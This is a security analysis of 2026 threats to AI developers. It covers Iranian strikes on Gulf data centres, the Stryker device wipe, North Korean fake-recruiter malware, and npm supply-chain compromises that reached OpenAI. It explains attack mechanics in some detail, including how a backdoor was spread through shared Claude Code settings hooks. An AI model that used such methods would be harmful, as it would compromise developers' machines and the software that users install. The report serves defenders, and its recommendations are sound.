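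Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues reported in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that satellite images later showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain. Amazon declined to comment. The images support Iran's claim that it hit the sites, but the missiles did not take a working data hub out of service.

On September 15 AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It had "exhausted every option" in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. It is unclear whether the March drone attacks alone made the Bahrain data unrecoverable or whether later attacks ruined equipment that AWS might have saved.

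By then the outage had lasted more than six months, and AWS was still trying to restore the other two UAE zones. It was replacing damaged equipment and promised an update "in the coming months", according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

### Iran's reasons and its list of targets

The Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the US military. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) notes that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) cites reports that the US used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in its campaign.

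Neither fact shows that the damaged sites did military work, since Amazon has data centers in many countries. Andrew Reddie, a public policy professor at Berkeley, told CNN that one building can hold both military and commercial data. Iran could not easily tell from outside what a building held, and the difference may not have mattered much, because the strikes caused economic damage and made news either way.

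Early in the war the Guards published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. In April they threatened Apple, Intel, Meta, Oracle and others, and told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces. Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. Dubai denied it the same day, but the denial is not conclusive, because the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that UAE authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes, according to DW.

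The threat that most directly concerned a frontier AI developer also came in April, when Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has been attacked by Iran, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The location was not publicly known, but a building site of this size is hard to hide, and the research organization Epoch AI tracks its progress with satellite images.

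### Has OpenAI pulled back from Stargate UAE?

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned AI campus led by G42, an Emirati AI company. It is supposed to cost $30 billion and use 1 gigawatt of power, a fifth of the campus's planned total. Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was reconsidering the rest of the campus and would probably spread it over several sites. G42 said work was going as planned.

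Five days later, ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Financial Times report, said OpenAI had paused its plans to lease the data center after similar sites were damaged. This implies that OpenAI had not signed a lease. The company had told Reuters only that it was making "good progress" on its priorities in the UAE, which is consistent with having no lease.

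The war may not be the only reason for the pause. Fattah and colleagues report that OpenAI had already pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad. The company still has ties to the UAE. On November 2 its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi while seeking Gulf money for a new funding round, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). The main agreement covers the use of OpenAI's software at the state oil company, so it is little evidence about the lease.

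Construction has continued. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated in November, projects that the first two buildings will start running in December 2026 with 200 megawatts of power. That projection relies partly on a satellite image taken in November 2025, before the war. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips, so if OpenAI left, G42 would have to find another user for them.

### How hackers turned Stryker's own software against it

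An attack on Stryker on March 11, 2026, left employees around the world unable to work, and the company sent many of them home. The Iranian intelligence ministry's Handala persona claimed credit and, according to the Justice Department, called the attack retaliation for cyberattacks on Iran and its allies.

According to Paubox, a healthcare email company, the hackers took over an administrator account on Stryker's Windows network. They used it to create a new account with the highest level of control over the company's Microsoft cloud. This gave them access to Intune, a Microsoft tool for managing laptops and phones. Intune has a command for erasing lost or stolen devices, which the hackers sent to about 80,000 devices.

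Antivirus software was unlikely to stop this because the command came from Stryker's real management system. The company first said it had found no malware. Its *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this on March 23, saying the hackers had hidden their activity with a malicious file, which could not spread.

The wipe also reached personal phones that employees had set up for work. Many people lost photos and the eSIM details that connect a phone to its mobile network, according to Security Risk Advisors' *Stryker Corporation Cyberattack* (2026). An employee whose phone is wiped may also lose the second factor needed to sign in again, which would slow the recovery.

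The attack interrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Hospitals had to reschedule some operations that needed custom implants. Prosecutors said that some hospitals in Maryland cut their connections to the company as a precaution and that the disruption interfered with emergency care. Clinicians there had to describe patients' conditions by radio.

Stryker's medical products remained safe to use. Some of its services ran in Amazon's and Google's clouds, separate from the office network, and kept working. By April 10 the company had restored its operations worldwide, according to *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* (Whooley, 2026). The attack materially affected its first-quarter earnings, Cybersecurity Dive reported, but Stryker did not expect it to materially affect its full-year forecast.

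Hackers could do the same to an AI developer that manages its laptops this way. The developer can limit how many devices one command can reach and require a second administrator to approve any wipe. It should also manage its training clusters through a separate system with different administrators. Losing every laptop would then stop most office work for a while, but the model weights and training data would survive.

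### How a persona exaggerates, and how to read its claims

Iran's claims usually start from something real and overstate it.

| Claim | What other evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Handala wiped more than 200,000 Stryker devices | Investigators found about 80,000 |
| Handala took 50 terabytes of Stryker's data | Investigators found no sign that any data left the company |
| The Guards destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain | Satellite images show damage at two sites that were already out of service |
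| Iran hit an Oracle data center in Dubai | Dubai denies it, and the truth remains unclear |

Handala's figure of more than 200,000 devices was at least two and a half times too high. News outlets helped spread it. The Record reported it as fact about a week after the attack. VPNCentral's *Stryker confirms destructive cyberattack as Handala-linked incident disrupts global operations* pointed out that Stryker had not confirmed it.

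The hackers behind a persona risk very little by exaggerating, because an accurate count takes weeks and by then the first figure has already frightened customers and investors. Claims of theft are especially convenient because a victim with thousands of erased computers can't quickly check what the hackers copied before wiping them.

Handala also uses true details to make its threats more believable. In March it published personal information about roughly 190 people it linked to Israel's military or government, and told them it was watching them. It also emailed Iranian dissidents, claiming it had given their home addresses to "partners" in a Mexican drug cartel. Anyone who finds their real address in such an email has reason to call the police, but a correct address isn't evidence that the cartel is involved.

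Shutting down a persona's website achieves little. Handala's site was back online a day after the US government seized its domains, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026). Ari Ben Am, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told Insurance Journal (2026) that Handala had previously lost dozens of channels and accounts without slowing down much.

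A company named on such a site should check separately whether the hackers got in, what they copied and what they destroyed. A genuine internal document is good evidence that the hackers reached some of the company's data, or a supplier's, but it does not prove that they took 50 terabytes. The Record says that Handala posted information stolen from Stryker, which seems to conflict with the investigators' finding of no theft. The material may have come from somewhere else, or the hackers may have copied too little to leave a trace.

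Victims' statements need checking as well, since a company or government under attack wants to sound in control. Stryker's early assurance about malware was wrong, though it may have been an honest mistake. Findings from outside investigators and filings with financial regulators are usually more reliable than what either side publishes in the first few days.

### Drones and hackers compared

The attacks on Amazon and Stryker began ten days apart, and each was among the most damaging of its kind in the war.

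| | Strikes on Amazon | Cyberattack on Stryker |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Sites within range of Iran's drones and missiles | Offices and employees worldwide, including in the United States |
| What it destroyed | Buildings, equipment and data with no outside copy | Data and settings on about 80,000 devices |
| Who else suffered | Banks, apps and other customers that relied on the sites | Hospitals waiting for products or worried about their connections |
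| Repair time | Still unfinished after six months | About a month |

Damage from cyberattacks takes less time to repair than damage from physical attacks because the machines survive. Stryker could reinstall the software on a wiped laptop, while AWS has to replace damaged equipment in countries that Iran is still attacking. Recovery from a cyberattack would take longer if the hackers also destroyed the company's backups.

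Most of Iran's drones miss, but they are cheap enough that each hit costs Iran a tiny fraction of the price of a large data center. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that Iran had launched 5,208 drones by May 6 and that 253 of them hit something, or about one in 21. If a drone costs $35,000, each hit costs about $735,000.

Iran's main expense in the Stryker attack may have been the hackers' time, though no public estimate of the cost exists. The attack depended on a vulnerable administrator account, and a more careful company might have kept the hackers out. Amazon's customers, however, could not have stopped the drones. Strikes also invite a military response, and the United States has attacked an Iranian data center in return.

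For an AI developer whose computers are all in the United States, hacking is therefore the main Iranian threat. A developer that also uses data centers in the Gulf has to prepare for both.

### Should AI companies still use the Gulf?

Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that the war has not changed the region's main advantages. Gulf governments can spend $30–50 billion on a single gigawatt of computing and wait decades for a return. Energy in the Gulf is cheap, and the region is close to users in South Asia, where a signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel to the Gulf and back, compared with 150–200 for the US East Coast.

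Some companies evidently agree. Microsoft planned to open a group of Saudi data centers to customers in November 2026, and Amazon has promised up to 50 megawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, said in September that demand had not slowed.

The UAE is also redesigning the campus for wartime. Reuters's sources described plans for interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Some buildings may go underground, and the most sensitive data may be stored inside mountains.

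Some doubt that this will be enough. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA told CNN that little can be done to harden data centers against bombs and drones, because they are essentially giant warehouses full of expensive equipment. Insurance is becoming more expensive and sometimes impossible to get. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University and an AI investor, warned that without long-term commitments from Western companies, the Gulf could end up with "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

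Walls and protection for servers would add 5–7 percent to the cost of a data center, according to a security company that sells such products. For Stargate UAE, that would be $1.5–2.1 billion. The protection might be worth the cost to limit damage from a small drone, but it would probably not stop a cruise missile.

Soliman thinks air defenses can protect the sites, since about 95 percent of Iran's drones and 93 percent of its ballistic missiles did not hit anything. Those averages are less reassuring for a single valuable target. Suppose Iran sends 20 drones at one data center and each has a 5 percent chance of getting through, independently of the others:

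1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The chance of at least one hit would be 64 percent. Extra defenses around the site would lower it, but Iran could send more drones. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first two Stargate UAE buildings at $7.6 billion, so even one hit could be very expensive.

Spreading the campus over several sites would limit the damage from each attack. This works well for computers that answer users' questions, because a site with spare capacity can take over another's work, but less well for a large training run, whose chips work best close together.

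The Gulf's location is also more useful for answering users than for training, which can happen anywhere. Saving a tenth of a second by being closer to users matters in a spoken conversation, but hardly anyone will notice it when a model spends half a minute on an answer.

AI developers can therefore reasonably serve nearby customers from the Gulf, as long as they can move the service elsewhere at short notice. The case for training frontier models there is weaker while the war continues. A developer that trains there anyway should keep recent checkpoints in another country, because the customers who lost data in Bahrain were those with no copy outside the region.

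Leasing protects a developer from some of the financial loss, because Gulf states often provide the capital for these projects and would bear much of the cost of a ruined building. The developer would still lose the computing power. Even with thicker walls, it would remain a potential target for as long as Iran saw it as a supplier to the US military.

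## How does North Korea use fake recruiters against developers?

North Korean hackers pose as recruiters and trick software developers into running malware during a fake hiring process. The best-known campaign, Contagious Interview, has been running since at least 2022. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that the hackers behind it infected at least 30,000 devices in about 100 countries between December 2025 and July 2026. They often claim to be hiring for AI companies, but their clearest aim is to steal cryptocurrency.

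### A job application from the target's side

A North Korean hacker posing as a recruiter writes to a developer on LinkedIn or a freelance work site and offers an attractive job. The hacker often claims to work for a real company, so a developer who looks it up may find a genuine website and staff. Starks (2026), in *International security agencies warn about North Korean hackers exploiting job seekers*, quotes a joint US, Japanese, Australian and German warning that the hackers often impersonate AI and cryptocurrency companies and have also used recruiting services.

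After a friendly exchange, the fake recruiter sets a coding test. One recruiter wrote "I would like to verify your technical abilities" and asked the candidate to download a file, according to Slashdot's *North Korean Hackers Posed as Recruiters. They Infected 30,000 Devices Worldwide* (2026). The download usually looks like an ordinary software project, but running it, or in some cases just opening it, also starts hidden software that lets the hackers into the computer.

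Some candidates get an invitation to a video call instead. The meeting page displays a message about a technical problem, with instructions to fix it by running a command that installs the malware. Security specialists call this trick ClickFix. In one attack that Google Cloud describes, the hackers messaged the victim from a hijacked Telegram account, set up a fake Zoom meeting and reportedly showed an AI-generated video.

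Developers are good targets for these tricks because they run other people's code every day. They may also be used to pasting commands from websites into their computers, which an accountant might refuse to do.

### Why a developer's computer is valuable

Cryptocurrency is the quickest thing on a developer's computer to turn into money. A wallet program stores the secret key that controls its owner's coins. A thief who copies the key can send the coins elsewhere, and no bank can reverse the payment.

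Hackers can use saved passwords and access tokens to get into the developer's accounts, which may include work accounts. Cloud keys, strings of characters that let a program use a company's servers, often work without a second factor, and developers sometimes leave them in a text file while testing. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a multimillion-dollar cryptocurrency theft in which North Korean hackers misused Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a company's servers.

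Keys to AI models can also be resold. Criminals sell access to a victim's account and leave the victim to pay the bill, which has exceeded $100,000 a day in some cases, according to *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen does not link this trade to North Korea.

Source code can reveal more passwords, as well as flaws that the hackers could exploit later. If the developer can change the code, the hackers can use that access to reach colleagues. They can also reach everyone who installs a popular package through its maintainer, which is why North Korean hackers deceived the maintainer of axios.

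The four governments warned that an infection gives the hackers "opportunities to infiltrate organizations employing targeted developers", according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026). In a similar campaign that investigators uncovered in April 2026, the hackers stayed on victims' computers after emptying their wallets, hoping the victims would later find work at other technology companies.

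### The hackers behind Contagious Interview and the number of victims

Unit 42 named the campaign and attributed it with moderate confidence to a North Korean state-backed group. In September 2026, the four governments called the group WaterPlum and placed it under the 313 General Bureau of the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department, not under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. Some of WaterPlum's members also take remote IT jobs under false identities.

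The group stole at least $10.71 million and took funds or login details from more than 7,000 wallets. That comes to about $1,500 per wallet, or $360 per infected device. The total is a small part of North Korea's yearly income from financial crime. The hackers in the April case stole up to $12 million with the same kinds of malware, so the two totals may overlap.

Even if every wallet came from a different device, about three-quarters of the infected devices yielded no wallet. The figures do not show how many of those devices belonged to people with access to a company's systems. That number would matter more to an AI developer than the amount of cryptocurrency stolen.

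### UNK_DeadDrop's coding tests by email

Naumaan and Rubio (2026), of the security company Proofpoint, describe a very likely North Korean group, which the company calls UNK_DeadDrop, that skips most of the conversation with its targets. Over six weeks in April and May 2026, the group sent more than 250 emails to people at almost 100 organizations, mostly in the United States. Many recipients worked in technology, education, business services or finance.

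The first emails offered programming jobs at companies including a pharmacy business, a mortgage service and a recruitment agency for AI and cryptocurrency talent. One job was "Agent Lead Developer". Later emails asked the recipient to review or test a project, sometimes with the prospect of a job. The last batch involved software that lets AI agents make payments.

Each email linked to a project on GitHub or GitLab, websites where programmers store and share code. The projects were convincing, with a realistic structure, working programs and references to real technical standards. Recipients were instructed to download the project and open it in a code editor, such as Microsoft's VS Code or the AI-assisted editor Cursor.

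Many code editors can run tasks automatically when a user opens a project, and UNK_DeadDrop used this feature to start its malware. VS Code first showed a prompt asking whether the user trusted the project, but Cursor showed no warning, so opening the folder there was enough to start the malware.

The malware looked for wallets first, and the Windows version searched for 35 browser wallet extensions and 18 standalone wallet programs. On Macs and Linux computers, the malware waited five minutes after taking the wallet data, then showed a fake password box. It used the password to gain full control of the computer and copy the system's store of other passwords. It also installed an add-on, disguised as a Google service, that restarted the malware whenever the user opened the editor.

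The malware deleted its files from the project afterward, so a candidate who became suspicious and checked the folder again might find nothing wrong.

Proofpoint has not found shared servers or other direct links between UNK_DeadDrop and Contagious Interview, so it tracks them separately. It thinks it possible, "or even likely", that UNK_DeadDrop is a more mature version of Contagious Interview. The main changes are the use of email, malware that is harder to notice and a steady supply of new projects. These let the hackers approach more people with less effort. Naumaan and Rubio do not say how many recipients opened a project.

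### How Claude Code's settings spread a backdoor

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that suspected North Korean hackers had used a coding assistant's settings to spread malware inside companies. The group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE (formerly UNC1069), broke into several cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026).

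Cornelißen reports that the break-ins started on job sites, with fake recruiters whose profile pictures were recognizably AI-generated. The recruiters sent people to fake meeting pages, where a supposed diagnostic program gave the hackers access to the victims' computers and, from there, to the companies' internal code. The hackers named their GitHub access tokens after Microsoft Copilot so that anyone checking the tokens might take them for part of an approved AI tool.

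They then changed the settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can edit files and run programs on a developer's computer. The next time somebody started Claude Code in one of the altered projects, it downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME.

This worked because programmers on a team share settings as well as code. Each of them downloads a copy of the project from a central store and regularly receives everyone else's changes. The project can include a settings file for the coding assistant, so it behaves the same way for the whole team. The file can also make the assistant run a command at certain moments, such as when it starts. A team might use this to check that everyone has the right version of a tool.

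Anyone who can change that file can therefore run a command on the computers of colleagues who use the assistant. If 40 people work on a project with Claude Code, the hackers need to deceive only one of them, because the other 39 could infect their computers just by updating the project and starting work.

A command of this kind runs automatically, so the hackers did not need a flaw in Claude Code or have to persuade the AI model to do anything harmful. Even a model that would refuse to install malware offers no protection. Prompting the developer to confirm that they trust the project would not help much either, because the project belongs to their employer.

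Other coding tools have similar files, and other hackers have misused them. AI Productivity describes malware in 32 npm packages that wrote itself into the settings of both Claude Code and VS Code, so the method alone does not show that an attacker is North Korean.

The known victims in Google's case were cryptocurrency organizations, and the case does not involve an attack on Anthropic. It is still a close precedent for an AI developer, whose engineers share code in the same way and probably use coding assistants more than most engineers do. Google has not published how many people downloaded the backdoor.

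### Do the hackers want AI secrets?

A fake job offer in an AI company's name is weak evidence that the hackers want that company's secrets. The victim is the applicant, who may work elsewhere, and AI jobs are good bait because many programmers want them.

There is better evidence that the hackers sometimes approach people who already work in AI. In January 2026 Recorded Future linked Contagious Interview to 3,136 targeted internet addresses and listed AI among the affected industries, according to Briefly's *North Korean PurpleBravo Campaign Targeted 3,136 IP Addresses via Fake Job Interviews*. But the list also included marketing, financial services and general software development. Proofpoint says UNK_DeadDrop's targets include AI engineers who work with cryptocurrency.

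The hackers' actions after breaking in also suggest that money is their main goal. UNK_DeadDrop's malware took wallet data before passwords, and MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's known victims in the Claude Code case all dealt in cryptocurrency. SentinelOne's *Contagious Interview* found that the campaign mostly targets people in the cryptocurrency industry, though the report lists intelligence collection as another purpose.

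In a less typical recent case, a North Korean group called TraderTraitor infected the Mac of an engineer at an IT services company with no connection to cryptocurrency, according to SentinelOne's *Don’t Call Us, We’ll Call Your APIs* (2026). The hackers may have wanted to reach the company's customers, and SentinelOne still describes the group as financially motivated. North Korea has also used fake jobs against the defense industry since at least 2020, so it can use the same approach to look for secrets.

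None of these accounts shows North Korean hackers using a fake job to steal model weights or AI research. The evidence best fits a simpler explanation, that the hackers target AI engineers because, like other developers, they have wallets and keys. AI developers' code is still at risk, because Contagious Interview's malware can take source code too, and the hackers can decide what it is worth after they have it.

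### Defenses and their limits

As with Iran's fake coding tests, candidates should do the test on a disposable virtual machine or a spare laptop. This protects them only if they don't sign in to their email, GitHub or wallet on it. Developers should take the same precaution outside interviews, because someone who would be careful with a job test might open UNK_DeadDrop's request for a code review without the same caution.

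AI companies can help applicants by running their tests on a website and announcing that they never ask anyone to download a project. This makes an impostor easier to spot, but only for applicants who have seen the announcement.

Warnings in code editors are less reliable, because people often have to dismiss them to do anything useful. Security Alliance, which helps victims of cryptocurrency theft, heard from three people in one month who had lost large sums this way. All three had told VS Code to trust the project so that they, or an AI tool, could inspect it, but none had run its code directly. Reading the files on GitHub's website would have been safer, since a browser displays them without starting the project's tasks.

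Cornelißen recommends that companies review every change to shared settings as carefully as a change to the program itself, and name the people who must approve it. Reviewers should be most suspicious of commands that download or run something. Requiring a second person's approval would probably have made MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's method harder, because a hacker using one developer's account could not have made the change alone.

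Approval can fail if the hackers control an account that can override the rule, or if a reviewer approves a file without checking it closely because it looks dull. It also covers only the shared copy, so malware already on a laptop can still change the settings there. It is safer for reviewers to read the proposed change on the website, because if they download it and start the assistant, they may run the command they were supposed to check.

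Keeping keys off laptops reduces what a thief can take. A company can store its keys in a central service that issues temporary ones, each limited to one task, so a copied key soon stops working. But an intruder who controls the laptop may be able to request new keys whenever the developer is signed in. This is another reason to require a separate computer for access to model weights. For cryptocurrency, a hardware wallet keeps the secret key on a small device where the owner has to approve each payment, though the owner can still approve a fraudulent one.

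Hackers may have infected new employees' personal computers months before they were hired, so an AI developer should give them a clean, company-managed laptop on the first day and block access to work accounts from any other device. It should also invite them to report any suspicious interview they had while looking for a job, and promise not to hold it against them. Many won't know that anything happened, so they need the clean laptop even if they have nothing to report.

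## How does North Korea poison software packages, and how did one reach OpenAI?

North Korean hackers take over the account of a programmer who maintains a popular package, then publish a new version that installs malware. On March 31, 2026, they did this to axios, a package that programs use to exchange data over the web. OpenAI's automated process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. OpenAI thinks the hackers probably did not get its signing certificate, but replaced it anyway.

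### How an install runs code that nobody has read

Most packages need other packages, known as dependencies. A programmer who installs a package for drawing charts may also get one that handles dates, and another that the date package needs. The installer fetches them all automatically. A project can easily end up with hundreds of packages, and hardly anyone reads all their code.

The installer also selects which version to fetch. Version numbers usually have three parts, such as 1.14.0, and package authors change the first part to warn that the new version may not work with older programs. Many developers therefore specify a range. In npm, "^1.14.0" means any version from 1.14.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and npm normally installs the newest one. A project can therefore receive version 1.14.1 a minute after its author publishes it, without anyone on the project changing anything.

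Many projects keep a lockfile, which records the exact versions from an earlier install so that npm can fetch the same ones again. The lockfile protects a project until somebody updates it or sets up a system that ignores it.

A package can also include an install script, which npm runs as soon as it downloads the package. Legitimate scripts prepare a component for the user's type of computer. The script has the same permissions as the person or pipeline installing the package, so a malicious one can read their files and contact a server abroad, even if the project never uses the package.

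### How the hackers poisoned axios

The attack began about two weeks earlier with a version of the fake-meeting trick that North Korean hackers use on job seekers. According to the lead maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace. It had the company's branding, what seemed to be staff profiles, and channels that shared the company's LinkedIn posts. A Microsoft Teams meeting followed, with several people apparently present. The maintainer saw a message that something on their computer was out of date and installed the "missing item", which gave the hackers control of the computer.

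The hackers now had the maintainer's npm login. They did not change axios's own code but added one dependency, plain-crypto-js, a package they had made and axios never used. The times below are in UTC and come from the maintainer's account and Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| March 30, 05:57 | The hackers publish a harmless version of plain-crypto-js |
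| March 30, 23:59 | They publish a second version with a malicious install script |
| March 31, 00:05 | An automated scanner run by the security company Socket flags it |
| March 31, 00:21 | The hackers publish axios 1.14.1, which installs plain-crypto-js |
| March 31, about 01:00 | They publish axios 0.30.4, which does the same, and users start to report the problem |
| March 31, 03:15 | npm removes both bad versions of axios |

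The scanner caught the malicious script 16 minutes before the first bad version of axios appeared, when the script's package still had no connection to axios. The hackers probably published two bad versions because some projects still use the older 0.x series, and a version range such as "^0.30.3" does not include 1.14.1.

The install script fetched a backdoor for Windows, Mac or Linux. It then deleted itself and put a clean file in its place, so someone who inspected the package afterward would have found nothing suspicious.

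The hackers also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and used it to delete the first public warnings. A second maintainer responded but could not lock the hackers out because the stolen account had higher permissions, according to Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise*. That maintainer had to contact npm directly.

The two series of axios normally have over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). At a steady rate, 100 million a week is about 600,000 an hour. The number of victims was certainly much lower, because lockfiles kept many projects on older versions and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Data from the security company StepSecurity is a better guide. Its monitoring tool detected suspicious connections to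 the hackers' server in more than 12,000 projects, according to Tenable.

Larsen and colleagues at Google attributed the attack to UNC1069, the financially motivated group that overlaps with Sapphire Sleet. The backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before, and someone had connected to the backdoor's control server through a VPN address the group had also used.

### What happened inside OpenAI

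OpenAI runs part of its build pipeline on GitHub Actions, a service that runs lists of steps, called workflows, to test or release software. On March 31, the workflow that signs its Mac apps downloaded and ran axios 1.14.1, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT's desktop app, the Atlas browser and two versions of the coding tool Codex. It also had access to the credentials for notarization, an automated Apple check that an app must pass before a Mac will open it without a warning.

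OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate. It cited when the malware ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps and other factors it did not list. A workflow often loads a secret only when a step needs it, so malware that runs earlier may find nothing. OpenAI did not publish the exact times, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

The design of the backdoor makes OpenAI's conclusion more believable. According to Google, the malware sent its server some details about the computer, then checked for instructions every 60 seconds. To copy a certificate, the hackers would probably have had to notice OpenAI's machine among thousands of others and send it the right command. Signing jobs often run on machines that exist for only a few minutes, which would have left the hackers little time.

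OpenAI also found no evidence that the hackers had reached users' data or its intellectual property, or altered its software. It had hired an outside forensics company to help investigate.

OpenAI named two configuration errors in its workflow. The workflow referred to an action, a reusable step, by a floating tag, which can later point to different code. It should have used a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. The workflow also had no minimum release age, a setting that makes the installer refuse any version published too recently.

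The second error, setting no minimum age for packages, probably mattered more. Both bad versions of axios were online for less than three hours, so a minimum age of even one day would have kept them out. Pinning the third-party step to a commit hash would have kept the step's own code from changing, but the step might still have fetched the newest axios if it allowed a range of versions.

### What a thief could have done with the certificate

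A thief with the certificate could have passed off a malicious program as OpenAI's, but would still have had to trick people into installing it, perhaps through an advertisement or an email linking to a fake download page. A fake version of Codex would have suited North Korean hackers, because the people who install Codex are programmers.

The certificate would not have given the thief access to model weights or users' conversations, or let them replace the real app on OpenAI's website. The hackers who broke into SolarWinds were in a stronger position because the company itself signed their backdoor and delivered it to customers.

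A fake Mac app would also have needed Apple's notarization to open without a warning. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate, and checked that all the earlier ones were its own. After that, a Mac would have blocked the fake app unless the user deliberately overrode the protection.

On April 10, OpenAI announced that it had signed new versions of its Mac apps with a new certificate, and it gave users until May 8 to update. If it had revoked the old certificate at once, Macs could have refused to open newly downloaded, genuine copies of its apps. The delay was reasonable because the block on notarization had already removed most of the danger, and OpenAI said it would revoke the old certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

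### Did OpenAI's new controls hold?

The first known test of OpenAI's new controls came on May 11, three days after the deadline for updating. In six minutes, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web apps, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware infected the devices of two OpenAI employees.

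This attack did more damage at OpenAI than the axios one. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware got into some of the internal source code repositories that the two employees could access and stole "limited credential material". Those repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, Mac and iPhone apps, and the company said its Android signing keys were also affected. OpenAI did not say whether the attackers had copied any of the certificates. It found no misuse of the certificates and no theft of other code, but it replaced all the certificates. Mac users who had just updated their apps had to update them again by June 12.

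OpenAI had started introducing a minimum release age after the axios attack, but the two devices did not have the new settings yet. The company said the settings would have prevented the download. That is very likely true, because an outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 to 26 minutes and npm removed the bad versions that evening, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*. The incident is therefore weak evidence against release delays, but it shows that OpenAI needed more than six weeks to apply a fairly simple setting everywhere.

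The location of the certificates is harder to excuse, because the axios attack had already put one at risk. Companies can keep a signing key in a separate device or service that signs files on request and never releases the key. An intruder might then get one malicious file signed but could not steal the key and use it for months.

North Korea was not behind the TanStack attack. ThreatLocker, a security company, attributes it to TeamPCP, a loose group of criminals that steals passwords and extorts companies. "They are not a state actor," the security researcher Charlie Eriksen told KrebsOnSecurity (2026), adding that they seemed to want a mixture of money, disruption and attention. In August Australian police arrested two men accused of belonging to the group. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges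 between them. No court has yet ruled on the case.

TeamPCP allegedly also attacked the French AI developer Mistral AI, according to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*. KrebsOnSecurity reports that in March the group poisoned LiteLLM, a program that connects users to more than 100 AI models, and collected cloud keys and other secrets from over 2,500 organizations. On the public evidence, these criminals have taken more from AI companies through poisoned packages than North Korea has.

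Other people may have carried out later attacks with the same malware. The code of TeamPCP's self-spreading program appeared online in May, and the group offered a $1,000 prize to whoever used it to compromise the most popular packages.

### How a harmless decoy helped poison Mastra

In June 2026 North Korean hackers attacked Mastra, a toolkit that programmers use to build AI agents. They published malicious versions of more than 140 of its packages. Snyk's *A forgotten contributor account compromised the entire mastra npm package scope* explains that the hackers used the account of a former contributor, which still had permission to publish.

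As with axios, the hackers did not touch the toolkit's own code. They added a dependency called easy-day-js, an imitation of dayjs, a real package for handling dates that has about 57 million downloads a week. Microsoft (2026) reconstructed the order of events:

1. At 07:05 UTC on June 16, the hackers published easy-day-js 1.11.21, which contained only ordinary code copied from dayjs.
2. At 01:01 on June 17, they published version 1.11.22. It had the same date code and a malicious install script.
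3. At 01:20, they published the new Mastra packages, each of which asked for easy-day-js "^1.11.21".

That range accepts any version from 1.11.21 up to but not including 2.0.0. Both versions qualified, so npm installed the newer one, 1.11.22, and ran its script. A cautious programmer who looked up the version listed in Mastra's files would have found a harmless, working one.

A minimum release age would have blocked this attack. Suppose a programmer with a one-day minimum installed Mastra at 09:00 on June 17. The decoy was almost 26 hours old and would have passed. But easy-day-js 1.11.22 was only eight hours old, and so were the Mastra packages that depended on it. npm would have skipped both and installed the previous version of Mastra, which did not use easy-day-js.

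Microsoft noticed the attack because someone had published the new Mastra release by hand, from an account with an anonymous email address, while earlier versions had come from the project's automated release system. The project's public source code also had no matching change.

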